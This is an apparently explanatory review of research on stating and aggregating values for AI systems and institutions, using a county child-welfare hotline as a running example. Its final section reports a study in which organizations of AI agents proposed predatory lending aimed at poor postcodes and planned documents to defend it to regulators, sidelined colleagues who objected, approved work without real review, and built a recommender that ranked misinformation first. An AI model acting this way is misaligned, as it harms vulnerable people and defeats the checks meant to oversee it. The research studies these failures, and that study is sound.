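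Conscientious design also depends on who those parties are. Noriega and colleagues assume that the owner, the engineers and the users can reach a consensus about values. Designers should also consider the other people the system affects, called indirect stakeholders, but these people take no part in the decisions. At the hotline, the county is the owner, the model's developers are the engineers, and the screeners and supervisors are the users. The child and the parents would be indirect stakeholders, so the others could reach full consensus without them. This exclusion would occur before anyone had to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. The hotline is also not an online institution. The software can record that a visit took place, but what happens between a caseworker and a family in their home does not go through an interface.

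### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions jointly with what people value, without imposing one vision of a good life. This includes the AI system, the company that runs it, the market that funds the company and the state that regulates both.

They give three causes for the present misalignment. The first is that incentives at one level distort values at another. A user of a social network wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each figure is a convenient summary for the people who use it, but nobody can tell from the revenue whether it came from friendship or compulsive scrolling. This also happens where there is no revenue. At the hotline, the question of whether a child is safe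 becomes a prediction of placement, then a score, and then the highest score in the household.

Collective goals can also become hard to express. Political pressure on schools draws attention to standardised test scores, so voters and parents argue about how to raise them and stop discussing the goal of educating creative or well-rounded citizens. When something goes wrong, renegotiation is slow because democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades.

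Edelman and colleagues think these problems persist partly because designers represent values badly. One common method uses preferences, which rank some outcomes above others without recording why. If someone puts career before family, the ranking looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, but they cannot identify those choices from the ranking alone. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise notes that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values.

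The other common method is plain text, as in prompts, mission statements and AI constitutions. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers, refusing, and explaining the concepts could each count as helpful, and the instruction does not specify which is best. Text can also include slogans such as "family values", which may express a considered position about child welfare or only loyalty to a political side.

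They propose "thick models of value" instead. These constrain the form of a value but leave its content open, as a grammar constrains the form of sentences but not their content. Under one thick model, only criteria that are part of living well might count as values, which would exclude becoming rich merely as a means to something else. Under another, a norm might count only if a real community practises it. Thick models must be robust enough to distinguish real values from cravings, fads and outside pressure. They must represent shared norms and social roles as well as individual benefits. They must also include the reasons behind a value, so that people and machines can apply it in situations nobody foresaw.

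The complaint about text is fair for slogans but less so for the best current specifications. Edelman and colleagues put OpenAI's Model Spec in this category, but its chain of command provides a structure for resolving conflicts. Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for much of its guidance. Still, neither document gives a model a formal way to check that it has understood "helpful" correctly.

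The most developed thick model is moral graph elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, rather than asking them to vote for one. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to care about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values would make a person wiser if adopted in a given situation, and the researchers assembled these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

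That is an impressive level of agreement on such a subject, but it measures approval of a process. The method does not cover turning the graph into a chatbot's behaviour. Edelman and colleagues also warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to separate what people think from suggestions they merely accept. That warning applies here too, because a language model conducts these interviews.

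Of the five proposed applications, a new kind of market intermediary would change an institution the most. People now pay for an AI assistant by subscription, or the company earns money from their attention. An AI-enabled intermediary would instead negotiate with the company on behalf of thousands of users. It would establish what those users value, assess how far the assistant had contributed to it, and pay the company accordingly. A fitness provider could likewise earn money from its members' lasting vitality, whereas it now collects fees even from members who never turn up. The large group would have bargaining power that a single customer lacks, and auditable assessments would make it harder for a company to hide poor results behind usage figures.

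The proposal depends on a cheap way to measure whether people's lives are going well, and one that companies cannot manipulate. Its proponents list this among the open questions, along with who should bear the risk when results take years to appear. Attribution is also difficult. A gym member may feel more energetic because she has left a bad job, and the gym would still get paid. The intermediary would also add a new level to the stack, with its own incentives. If it competed for customers by advertising high flourishing scores, those scores could become targets that no longer track how well people's lives are going, as happened with daily active users.

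In their comparison of the three methods, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Their announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, calls the work a position paper. The paper makes a good case that preferences and slogans lose information, but nobody has yet tested whether thick models would keep that information inside a company with a revenue target.

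### Can anyone embed a value?

Some scholars of science, technology and society reject the idea that engineers can embed values in code, because they do not see values as fixed. On their view, known as co-production, society and technology shape each other, and values are among the results. People attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about, and the meaning of those values changes over time. For instance, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to require informed consent from patients in experiments.

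In an experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers value young women as customers and bid more to reach them, so it cost more to show the advertisement to women. The bias came from the auction, the advertisers' budgets and ideas about what women buy, so an inspector could read every line of the code without finding a preference for men.

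The critics also use Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system as an example against van de Poel. The system might be said to embody the defence of Israeli lives. If Hamas found a tactic that got missiles through, the code would be unchanged, so it would be hard to say whether the system still embodied that value or, if not, who had removed it. Other people see the same system as a tool of hegemony.

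Van de Poel could reply that his definition already allows for most of this. A dike overtopped by a record storm still embodied safety, because the test concerns normal circumstances. If such storms become normal, the dike no longer passes and its builders have to raise it. The job advertisement's realised result differed from the intended one, which calls for redesign, possibly of the auction rules. Iron Dome's critics can use the test to establish which value its builders designed it for and whether it serves that value, and still disapprove.

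This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it must concede that a system's embodiment of a value never depended on its design alone, since a change in the weather or in an enemy's tactics can end it. An assessor who found that the hotline embodied fairness would have to date the finding and state the conditions under which it held, including what the county meant by neglect at the time. The two sides are closer on what to do in practice than they sound. The critics also want redesign, but insist that it involve much more than rewriting code.

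### Who may redesign an institution

Even with an agreed method, someone must have the power to use it. In conscientious design, Noriega and colleagues give the owner the final decision. Chopra and Singh let a regulator rewrite the norms in their loan case. Van de Poel points out that users and operators also redesign systems, and that some people break the rules to change them. Edelman and colleagues call for collaboration between researchers, policymakers and the public, but do not say who could order a company or a market to change. A developer can fix every role and permission in an organisation made up only of software agents, but few human institutions have anyone with that power.

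The department that runs the hotline can replace the model, show a separate score for each child and change its screening policy, but it cannot change the state law on abuse reports or tell a judge when to order a placement.

This division will frustrate anyone who wants to design the model and the institution together, but it also protects families. A judge who is independent of the department can refuse a placement that the department wants. The department also relies on that independence when it defends placement as a measure of harm. If one authority designed the score, the screening rules and the court's procedure together, the judge would be a much weaker check on the score and the rules, and placement would be weaker evidence that the score had been right. The department can still redesign its own part and ask the legislature and the courts to consider changes to theirs. That will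 be slow, partly because it takes time to hear from people, such as the parents, who had no say in the design.

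## Can the values of a whole system be stated at all?

Model developers, safety engineers and institutional designers all need somebody to write down what a system ought to do. Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence doubts that anyone can do this for human values in general. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, he makes three claims:

- Alignment is not well defined, because it presumes a stable set of human intentions or values that researchers can identify.
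- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet it in every situation. Verification has limits, and rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times.
- A system that did meet its target could still cause harm through its interactions with other systems, people and institutions.

The first claim matters most for assurance because assurance needs a stated requirement to test against. Großmann accepts that developers can set and meet narrow targets, such as restricting a software agent to a list of approved actions, but he has doubts about broad ones.

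### Judging by results

Großmann argues that a bad outcome cannot by itself show that a system is misaligned, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may avoid it by luck. If a child died after a supervisor at the Allegheny hotline closed the report, many people would conclude that the system had failed, but the death alone would not show misalignment. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, so "misalignment" explains every failure and nobody can test for it.

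Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called the system aligned. If Transformers went on to severely damage society, anyone judging purely by consequences would have to change that verdict decades later. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known beforehand.

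This is a good objection to Chopra and Singh's definition, which judges a system only by its outcomes. But outcomes can still be evidence of whether a system met a standard set in advance. The county could announce the highest rate of serious injury it will accept among children whose reports it closes, and then count injuries. One death would not show that the county had missed its standard, but several years above the limit would be strong evidence that it had. The objection therefore rules out changing the standard after the event, but it doesn't show that no standard can exist.

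### Setting the target beforehand

Someone still has to choose the limit, and Großmann sees a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem in doing so.

The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. Even a narrow task like removing bias involves contested choices. When researchers removed gender stereotypes from a program's representation of words, they broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations were harmful and which were part of a word's meaning. The hotline's developers also had to decide whether a parent's use of publicly funded mental health care is a fair sign of risk or mostly a sign of poverty.

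The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. People's choices are incomplete evidence of their values, and some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a therapy. The work looks harmless, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related interaction.

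The dynamic problem is that values change. An agency can handle gradual change by dating its standards and revising them. Change is harder to handle when the system itself alters the values people judge it by, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Suppose the tool gives high scores to reports of truancy for several years, and supervisors come to regard truancy as serious neglect. The county would then judge the tool by an idea of neglect that the tool had helped to create, and its warnings would look more justified than they did at first. This differs from the feedback loop in predictive policing, where patrols distort the data but don't change what people count as burglary.

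Großmann gives the example that widespread contact with AI may make people more willing to accept AI agency. This is a conjecture, and he doesn't measure such a shift in a public agency. The county could look for one by keeping its original definition of neglect and asking an independent panel to apply both the old and new definitions to the same sample of reports. If the results were very different, the county would know that its standard had changed, but it would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

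### How often researchers state a target

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined what researchers in natural language processing say they are aligning. They started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. Of these, 1,089 contained at least two of their search terms, which included "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They grouped these papers by topic and dropped groups that were clearly about something else, such as medical text or code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment. The final set was the 281 of these that had a sociotechnical focus and dealt with text.

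The annotators labelled the behaviour that each paper aimed for, such as safety or the absence of toxic language. They most often chose "underspecified", which meant that the abstract did not clearly state a target. Some of these papers may state one in the body, but Dönmez and Falenska found similar problems when they read all the papers in the groups on values, morals and culture. Some papers relied on an established theory of values, while others used "values" for whatever they could measure or optimise. In 75 papers that treated alignment as optimising for preferences, researchers generally modelled people's values only indirectly, through ratings.

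The review covers only language-processing research, so it does not show how well a county agency states its aims. Nor does it show that specifying a target is impossible, since most of these researchers had not tried. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state what behaviour they want, which normative concept justifies it and whose judgements count. They concede that greater precision would not settle which concept should govern.

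### Three parties and three policies

A similar doubt motivates the fifth question from Osoba and colleagues. They argue that the idea of a single controlling value conflicts with most practical experience of ethical decisions, so somebody has to aggregate people's differing preferences.

A small example shows why aggregation is difficult. Suppose the county asks three parties to rank three policies for the reports it has discretion over. Under "Visit all", caseworkers investigate every report. Under "Score", they investigate only reports above a fixed score. Under "Judgement", supervisors decide which reports to investigate without seeing a score.

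Department managers want consistent decisions and don't have enough staff to visit every family. A parents' group wants a person to decide, and would rather have the county visit every family than use a score that singles out poor ones. A children's charity wants nobody to be missed, and thinks busy supervisors overlook more people than the county would miss by using the score.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
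|---|---|---|---|
| Department managers | Score | Judgement | Visit all |
| Parents' group | Judgement | Visit all | Score |
| Children's charity | Visit all | Score | Judgement |

The county then compares the policies in pairs:

- Score beats Judgement by two to one, with the votes of the managers and the charity.
- Judgement beats Visit all by two to one, with the votes of the managers and the parents.
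- Visit all beats Score by two to one, with the votes of the parents and the charity.

Each party ranks the policies consistently, and each vote between two policies has a clear majority, but no policy wins overall. Whatever the county adopts, two of the three parties would prefer the same alternative. Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. So does awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second, since each policy gets three points.

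If the county held a vote between two policies and put the winner against the third, the third policy would always win. If the first vote is between Score and Judgement, Score wins it and loses to Visit all. If the first vote is between Judgement and Visit all, Judgement wins it and loses to Score. An official who knew the rankings could choose the policy by choosing the order of the votes.

### What Arrow proved

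The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a cleverer voting rule cannot remove this difficulty altogether. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two voters who rank at least three options. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any combination of such rankings may occur, and the rule must always turn them into one consistent ranking for the group. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list the three conditions that Arrow placed on the rule:

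- The Pareto principle. If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship. No single voter's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule that always produces a consistent ranking can satisfy all three. Majority voting on each pair satisfies them, but it can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking, as it did for the county.

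The theorem shows only that every rule fails for some combinations of rankings, which may be rare. Of the 216 possible combinations of the three parties' rankings, only 12 produce a cycle. The difficulty also disappears if the options lie along a single line. For example, if the policies differed only in the number of visits, and each party preferred whichever was closer to its ideal number, majority voting among the three parties would always produce a winner. If Judgement leads to the fewest visits and Visit all to the most, the parents' group breaks this pattern, because it also cares about how the county chooses whom to visit.

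Researchers have made progress by changing the assumptions behind the impossibility results. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) uses a restricted model of preferences in which many well-known voting rules avoid many of these results. Designers can then defend a decision by citing the properties of the rule that produced it.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) deals with a harder case, in which people must agree on how an AI system should act across many situations and there are too many possible policies to list. It represents each policy as a point in a geometric space, based on how often the policy leads to each action in each situation. It can then adapt familiar voting methods, such as approval voting, by measuring the volume of regions in that space instead of counting options. This advances the part of the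 RAND question that was already the most developed. But the method requires a mathematical model of the environment and of what each person wants from it, both of which the county would first have to obtain.

### Honest answers and compromise

People may also misreport what they want. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines a proposal to model each person's answers to dilemmas about driverless cars and average the models across the population. It warns that this could be unfair to minorities and that people might answer strategically.

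Averaging people's answers gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the county asks how many needless investigations are acceptable for each endangered child it finds. The parents say 2, the managers 5 and the charity 11, so the average is 6. If the charity claims to want 20, the average rises to 9, which is closer to the 11 it wants. The county could use the median instead, which stays at 5 however much the charity exaggerates. But this works for a single number, and the median would also stay at 5 if the charity honestly believed 20 was right.

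Even a rule that encourages honesty offers little protection if someone has already changed what people want. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that manipulating a society's values can bias an AI system that follows those values.

Compromise is a different task because it can produce new options. The parents might accept a score if the county stopped using records of public services, and the charity might agree if the county also visited every family with a baby. Counting votes on the original three policies could not have produced this one. Finding it requires knowing why each party objects, which rankings omit and thick models of value are meant to preserve.

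### A fair process, and what it leaves open

One reply to the sceptics is to look for a fair way of choosing principles rather than for the right values. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. People who disagree about values could then still have reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Keeling reject two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", arguing that neither gives an AI system enough guidance across many uses and parties, and that neither has the right kind of justification.

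Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. For instance, the parties to a decision may have claims of different strengths. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a process should respect claims in proportion to their strength. At the hotline, a child in danger has a stronger claim than a family that wants to avoid an unnecessary visit, but there may be many such families for each child in danger.

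Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic about current methods. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of crowdsourcing, training on people's feedback, or training on a written constitution gives enough reason to believe that a controversial output is right, or makes it politically legitimate. The county has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a chatbot developer, because it works under state law and its decisions to remove children go before a judge. That gives the county some authority to choose a contested standard, though it does not make the standard correct.

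### Keeping the conflict

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that organisations can pursue conflicting measures without resolving the conflict. Its main example is fairness, and the arithmetic is easy to apply to the hotline.

Suppose the county receives reports on 1,000 families in each of two neighbourhoods. A child is in danger in 100 of the families in the first and 200 in the second. In both, the tool identifies 60 per cent of the endangered families, and half of its warnings are correct. It therefore issues 120 warnings in the first neighbourhood, 60 of them false, and 240 in the second, 120 of them false. Although the tool performs equally in both neighbourhoods on the first two measures, a safe family's chance of a false warning is about 7 per cent (60 in 900) in the first and 15 per cent (120 in 800) in the second.

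This follows from a formula that Alexandra Chouldechova derived:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of families with an endangered child, FNR is the share of those families that the tool misses, FPR is the share of safe families that receive a warning, and PPV is the share of warnings that are correct. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot make FNR, FPR and PPV all equal across them.

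Dai and Xiao would keep all three measures, because each represents somebody's idea of fairness. If the county published only the accuracy of its warnings and the share of endangered families it missed, its reports would no longer reflect the parents' complaint about false warnings. Dai and Xiao recommend setting an acceptable range for each measure. They cite a study of 18 real datasets in which Bell and colleagues found many models that came close to satisfying all the measures once small differences were allowed.

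That makes the impossibility result less alarming in practice, but somebody still has to decide whether a gap of eight percentage points is acceptable. Großmann agrees that people can build useful systems with inconsistent aims. He objects that managing those aims requires people to keep making normative choices, which Dai and Xiao's ranges would only record.

### Alignment as a continuing process

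*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) includes such choices in its definition of alignment. It treats alignment as an ongoing process in which people and autonomous agents put abstract values into practice in different settings, within the limits of what each can understand, while balancing the demands of groups that disagree. Großmann says this is closer to his own view, so the dispute is partly about whether to call this process "alignment".

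The definition comes from a review of 172 papers published up to November 2023. One researcher did the coding and read 85 papers in full after a second round of screening that favoured work on implementation over governance. That preference probably explains why the definition mentions people and agents but not institutions.

If the county treated alignment as a process, it would review its standards regularly and give any favourable assessment an expiry date. But it could review them every year and ignore the parents each time. One safeguard is a minimum standard that no review can lower. For AI systems, Dönmez and Falenska suggest using the philosopher Bernard Gert's "common morality" as that minimum, which rules out serious harm, deception and coercion. A child-protection agency sometimes has to coerce parents, so its minimum standard would need exceptions, and the parties would disagree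 about those too.

### Where the choice goes

Baum and Slavkovik argue that the disagreement keeps returning because aggregating people's views only moves the moral choices, often to places where few people notice them. Someone still decides who takes part, how to measure their views and which rule combines them. Seth Baum had already pointed out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that even the first decision is hard at the scale of a society, because a designer who wants AI to follow society's views must first define society.

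Their example is a social media company deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the dignity of a naked child but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it preserves the document and access to a picture in the public domain, but fails to protect the child's dignity. On a simple count, removal has one consideration in its favour and keeping the picture has two. The same judgements lead to different results depending on the rule for combining them. If the company permits any option with at least two favourable considerations, it may keep the picture but not remove it. If a single unfavourable consideration rules out an option, it may do neither.

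Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which reserves some decisions for particular individuals whatever the group prefers. Sen proved that no rule can always satisfy this condition along with other attractive ones. They suggest that in public systems, an institutional role can give someone a similar power to block a decision. The judge who can refuse a placement has such a power, and the county should not let a stakeholder vote override it.

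They want designers to state their assumptions and keep the results open to challenge and revision, rather than abandon aggregation. This seems the right response to the sceptics as well. The county can state values precisely enough for an assessor to test, provided it also states who chose them, by what rule and when. But it cannot present the result as simply what the community wants.

### Who sets the values in practice

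No recent trial seems to have let the people affected by a public system already in use set its values. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites earlier projects as evidence that participation can align outputs with local values. In one of these, WeBuildAI, workshops let participants shape how an algorithm was governed. But the paper suggests systematic comparisons between participatory and other systems as future research.

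The closest evidence on deployed public systems is discouraging. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about a police surveillance programme in Detroit, Oakland's rules on surveillance technology and the Allegheny tool. They found that agencies recorded what residents said and then left their systems largely unchanged. In Allegheny, procurement and design had closed off important choices before community engagement began. In Detroit, the process was fully documented but changed nothing. Oakland was a partial exception because it had one of the strongest American laws on community control of surveillance purchases, but the law's own organisers saw its clause for "exigent circumstances" as a way round it.

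Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem a "legibility trap". Agencies need records of participation, such as attendance counts and coded comments, so they favour contributions that fit the forms. Advice on where to set a threshold fits more easily than a demand that the county stop scoring families, even though the demand would constrain the county far more. This is an example of the relocation Baum and Slavkovik describe, because whoever writes the form has already limited the answers people can give.

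The study relies on documents, which are better evidence of what agencies recorded than of what officials did with it. Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases for their differences, so the cases cannot show how common the problem is. A shortage of staff may explain part of the problem. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied a municipality that was willing to examine how it governed an algorithm but lacked the capacity to involve citizens and civil society groups. The municipality had described the algorithm in a public register, but for ombudsmen and campaigners the entry raised more questions than it answered.

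## Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Suppose an employer gives two tests to 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 people pass each test, so an auditor who checks either test alone will find it fair. The employer hires everyone who passes both. In group A the same 50 people pass both tests, so all 50 get jobs. In group B the results are independent, so only half of the 50 who pass the first test also pass the second, and 25 get jobs.

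Neither test has a problem by the auditor's measure. The difference comes from how much the results overlap and from the employer's rule for combining them. If the employer hired everyone who passed at least one test, it would hire 50 people from group A and 75 from group B, so group B would have the advantage instead.

Something similar could happen at the Allegheny hotline. Suppose the county investigated only families with both a high score and a screener's recommendation, and that high scores and recommendations were each equally common in two neighbourhoods. If screeners relied on the records behind the score for one neighbourhood and on the caller's account for the other, more families in the first would have both. The county would then investigate more families there, even though neither high scores nor recommendations were more common there.

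Whether a property of each component also holds of the whole is the question of composition. For fairness, it has some exact answers.

### When fair parts stay fair

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the formal study of this problem. They mostly work with individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups. Someone first has to say how different any two people are for the purposes of a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision rule is fair if no two people's chances of a favourable decision differ by more than that distance:

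|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) is person u's chance and D(u, v) is the distance between u and v. The distance between two equally qualified people is 0, so they must have the same chance.

Rules that are each fair can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same person. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids on half of the chances to show each of them its advertisement. A grocer bids for the same space. It has good reason to think Ann buys more groceries, so it bids 80 per cent of the time for Ann and 20 per cent for Beth. The grocer wins whenever both advertisers bid, so Ann sees the job advertisement 10 per cent of the time and Beth sees it 40 per cent. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, some pair of individually fair rules will produce an unfair result however the platform settles ties. In a real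 example, fewer women than men saw Lambrecht and Tucker's advertisement for science jobs.

The platform can prevent the problem by choosing at random, before either advertiser bids, which one may consider a person. With a fair coin, Ann and Beth each see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time. This works with any fair rules and doesn't need the advertisers' cooperation. But Ann now sees no advertisement at all 35 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, so the platform sells less space.

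A small, fair difference can also grow when people get several chances. Suppose one applicant has a 10 per cent chance at every college and a slightly better one has 20 per cent, a difference that matches the distance of 0.1 between them. With two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 19 and 36 per cent. With five, they are 41 and 67 per cent, so the difference has grown from 10 points to 26. The gap closes again only when they apply to so many colleges that both are almost certain of a place.

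There is a condition under which the gap cannot grow. The existing colleges must be fair as a system and give everyone at least an even chance of a place, and any college that joins them must be fair and do the same. To see why, let r be the chance that all the existing colleges reject a person and s the chance that the new one does. The difference between two people's chances of ending up with nothing is

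r₁s₁ − r₂s₂ = r₁(s₁ − s₂) + s₂(r₁ − r₂)

If every r and s is at most ½ and neither difference exceeds D, the total is at most ½D + ½D = D. The same algebra applies to an employer who requires people to pass two tests, if each person has at most an even chance of passing each test and the two results are independent. In the opening example, the results in group A were not independent.

*Fair Pipelines* (2017) applies equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance whatever their group, to decisions made in stages. Suppose qualified members of one group are up to 1 + ε times as likely as those of another to pass the first stage, and those who pass are up to 1 + δ times as likely to pass the second. The whole process can then favour that group by a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ), so two advantages of 10 per cent make one of 21 per cent. If everyone in the opening example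 is qualified, the first factor is 1 and the second is 2. The auditor would have found the problem by checking the second test on people who had passed the first.

Later stages may also compare people only with those who are left. Suppose a firm hires people in pairs and later promotes the better of each pair. It could give two equally able applicants the same chance of a job, yet always pair one with a weak colleague and the other with a strong one, making the first more likely to be promoted. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) gives ways to choose the initial group that stay fair under a range of later scoring policies. A lottery would also be fair, but it would ignore ability, so *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) looks for the most useful selection that is still fair. It treats the original scoring rule as a black box, so nobody has to redesign it.

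Some selection problems have no fair solution. Dwork and Ilvento show that none exists when applicants arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary controls, and the firm doesn't know how many will come. A quota can also make fair selection impossible. Suppose a college must fill 100 places and give at least half to group A, which has 50 applicants, while group B has 250 with the same spread of ability. The college has to admit everyone in group A, which leaves 50 places for group B. At least one applicant in group B then has at most a 20 per cent chance of a place, although an equally able applicant in group A is certain of one.

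Measures that compare whole groups are easier to apply because nobody has to define how to measure similarity between individuals, but they can mislead an auditor when rules interact. Suppose advertisers of household goods bid heavily for new mothers, and an employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement. The employer bids more for all women and reaches many more women without children, so equal numbers of men and women now see the advertisement. New mothers still don't see it, and the employer may have no data on which women are new mothers.

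An equality test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of success, while half of another group have a 50 per cent chance and the rest 100 per cent. The group averages are equal for one attempt, but the average chances of succeeding at least once in two attempts are about 94 and 88 per cent. The system then fails the equality test, even though individuals' chances are closer together than before.

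For these reasons, Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of components alone cannot safely establish that a system is fair or unfair. Their theorems require an agreed measure of how similar people are, but the hotline's stakeholders would dispute that measure. The theorems also assume that each rule is fixed, but AI agents that read each other's messages change their behavior in response.

### Twelve tasks for an AI organization

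Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether a model that follows its behaviour specification when working alone still follows it as part of an AI organization, a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. They used Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

In ten of the twelve tasks, the organization was a consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client who wanted, for example, to increase a bank's lending profits or sell more painkillers. Each of these tasks drew on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so a real company had allegedly broken the law to achieve the same goal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and a team of coders built a news recommender and a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive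 care. The study compared every organization with a single agent running the same model. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent also received the list of roles and had to simulate the colleagues' discussion before writing its report.

Seven language models graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business success rubric came from student-style case competitions and covered matters such as innovation, cost savings and speed. The ethics rubric had eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the "ethics score" measures adherence to one developer's specification. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the code instead of using graders. They measured article views and the share of misinformation among 50 recommended articles in the recommendation task, and the cost per patient and the share of cases missed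 in the sepsis task.

With Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received top marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On the proposal to expand a social media business, for instance, single agents averaged 6.53 and organizations 3.41.

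The bank had noticed that poorer households and some minority communities brought in more revenue because they extended their loans and paid late fees. Given the bank's request, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable people and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education. Its proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. One organization of agents proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and designing loans that customers would keep refinancing. That proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of the organization's agents had raised ethical concerns, and it responded by planning documents to defend the policy to regulators.

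Language models might rate proposals higher just for cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, and were not told which system had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.38 for organizations and 0.72 for single agents. The language models' ratings of the same proposals averaged 0.42 and 0.85, so people also rated single agents higher, but by a somewhat smaller margin. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and only one of them rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

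### Narrow tasks and ignored colleagues

The transcripts suggest two ways the organizations went wrong. First, ethical constraints were lost when managers divided the work. Second, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but an agent whose only job was to project revenue usually did so without raising any. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent.

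Agents also ignored colleagues who objected. In the consultancy, some agents stopped emailing the objectors and developed the proposal without them. In the software team, coders had to approve each other's work, but they tended to just run the existing tests and approve it. One agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Having reviewers may have made matters worse if each agent assumed that another would do the checking.

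These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts. To confirm them, researchers would have to change how managers divide the work, or give objectors more power, and see whether the gap shrinks. Shen and colleagues leave remedies such as monitoring agents to future work.

The 90 sampled versions of the consultancy had 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and email links, but these differences didn't change the results much. If the structure is at fault, redrawing the organization chart may not fix the problem, because all 90 versions still divided the work and relied on colleagues to take objections seriously.

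### When only the model improves

The same study provides some of the best evidence for the model-first view. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model, and estimated how much of the difference between organizations and single agents remained. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics difference, Opus 4.1 | Ethics difference, Opus 4.5 | Business difference, Opus 4.1 | Business difference, Opus 4.5 |
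|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

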